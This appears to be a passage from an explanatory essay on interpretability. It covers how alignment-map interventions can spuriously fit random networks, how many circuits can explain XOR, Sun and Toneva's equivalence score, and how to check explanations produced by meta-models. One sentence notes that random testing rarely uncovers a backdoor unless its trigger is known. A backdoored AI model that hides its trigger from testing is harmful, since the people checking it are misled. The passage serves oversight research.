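The location of the replacement matters. A transformer can sort a list by counting how many entries are larger than each one, then moving each entry to the position given by its count. Replacing one of those earlier counts in the same way would also make the sorting program output "no", so finding counts inside a network doesn't show that it uses the counting program. A useful explanation has to specify which component performs each step.

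### Interventions that succeed too easily

Researchers often don't know where a network stores a variable, so they can train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to represent the variable. They replace the numbers for that variable with their values from another input, convert the full set back into activations, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

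Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can make any algorithm appear to fit any network that solves the same task. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. With flexible non-linear maps, the interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

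Intervention results therefore need a random-network control too. Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test stricter, but the test could then miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but it mentions no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. If a meta-model specifies the exact component and its values, researchers can test the explanation without training a map.

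### When two explanations describe the same mechanism

Several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network that gave the right answers by themselves) and an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit as logic gates. They also used interventions to test two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to map them onto the network.

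The number of explanations grew with network size and fell when a network had to learn several tasks, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control a network. For example, someone who wants to disable a behaviour may only need an explanation that correctly predicts which weight change will work. But an explanation chosen for this purpose doesn't establish that the network uses one algorithm rather than another.

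Sun and Toneva define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so their method makes variants of two networks by changing components that don't affect the answers. It then tests whether each network's hidden representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. With n trials, each containing two comparisons, the score is

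1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of times a network is closer to its own variant. In 100 trials, s = 200 means that the method can always tell the networks apart, so the score is 0. If s = 100, it does no better than guessing, and the score is 1.

On the same kind of sentence completion that Sutter and colleagues used, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method doesn't require a description of either mechanism, so it could help check a decompiler. Researchers would build networks that implement the program the decompiler proposes and compare them with the subject network.

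Whether two programs count as equivalent also depends on how detailed the description is. "Checks for repeated numbers" describes both the sorting and counting programs, while "sorts the list first" describes only some of them. The average score of 0.43 among Sun and Toneva's four sorting programs suggests that they share a good deal but differ in their later steps.

### Using one opaque model to explain another

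One objection to meta-models is that they use one opaque network to explain another. Nobody knows exactly how the meta-model reached its answer, and it may have learned shortcuts that fail on the networks people most want to understand. It may also be much larger than the network it explains, as the decompilers were.

Checking a program can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. An investigator can run a proposed program and the network on the same inputs, then test the program's steps with interventions. If the two agree on all of 3,000 random inputs, the investigator can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.1% of such inputs. According to Sun and Toneva, researchers can already automate the testing of candidate algorithms, but their methods for proposing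 candidates are largely ad hoc. A meta-model that is often wrong could still be useful for proposing candidates, provided that the tests catch its mistakes.

Free-text descriptions are harder to check because nobody can run them. "This model is cautious about medical advice" could fit many patterns of behaviour. Someone has to turn the description into predictions, and if a language model does this or judges the results, the check depends on another opaque model. A more specific statement, such as "this model refuses questions about drug doses but its base model answers them", is easier to test.

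Rare behaviours are also difficult to check. Another of Sun and Toneva's programs sorts a list of ten numbers and tests whether the differences between neighbouring entries are all equal. Taken literally, these instructions also accept ten copies of the same number, which is wrong. Only 10 of the 10 billion possible lists cause this error, so a million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Random tests are also unlikely to find a backdoor, unless the meta-model's explanation includes a trigger that an investigator can try.

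Some networks may have no short program that describes them. Sun and Toneva note that a complete algorithm for predicting the next token is difficult to write down, and that a search for the relevant components might select the whole model. A program as long and complicated as the network itself could pass every test without making the network easier to understand. Explanations of narrower behaviour may be more practical. For example, Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2's representations when predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation are closer to those it uses to identify parts of speech than its representations for tokens in general are. This similarity suggests a smaller task for which researchers could look for an algorithm, though it doesn't supply one.
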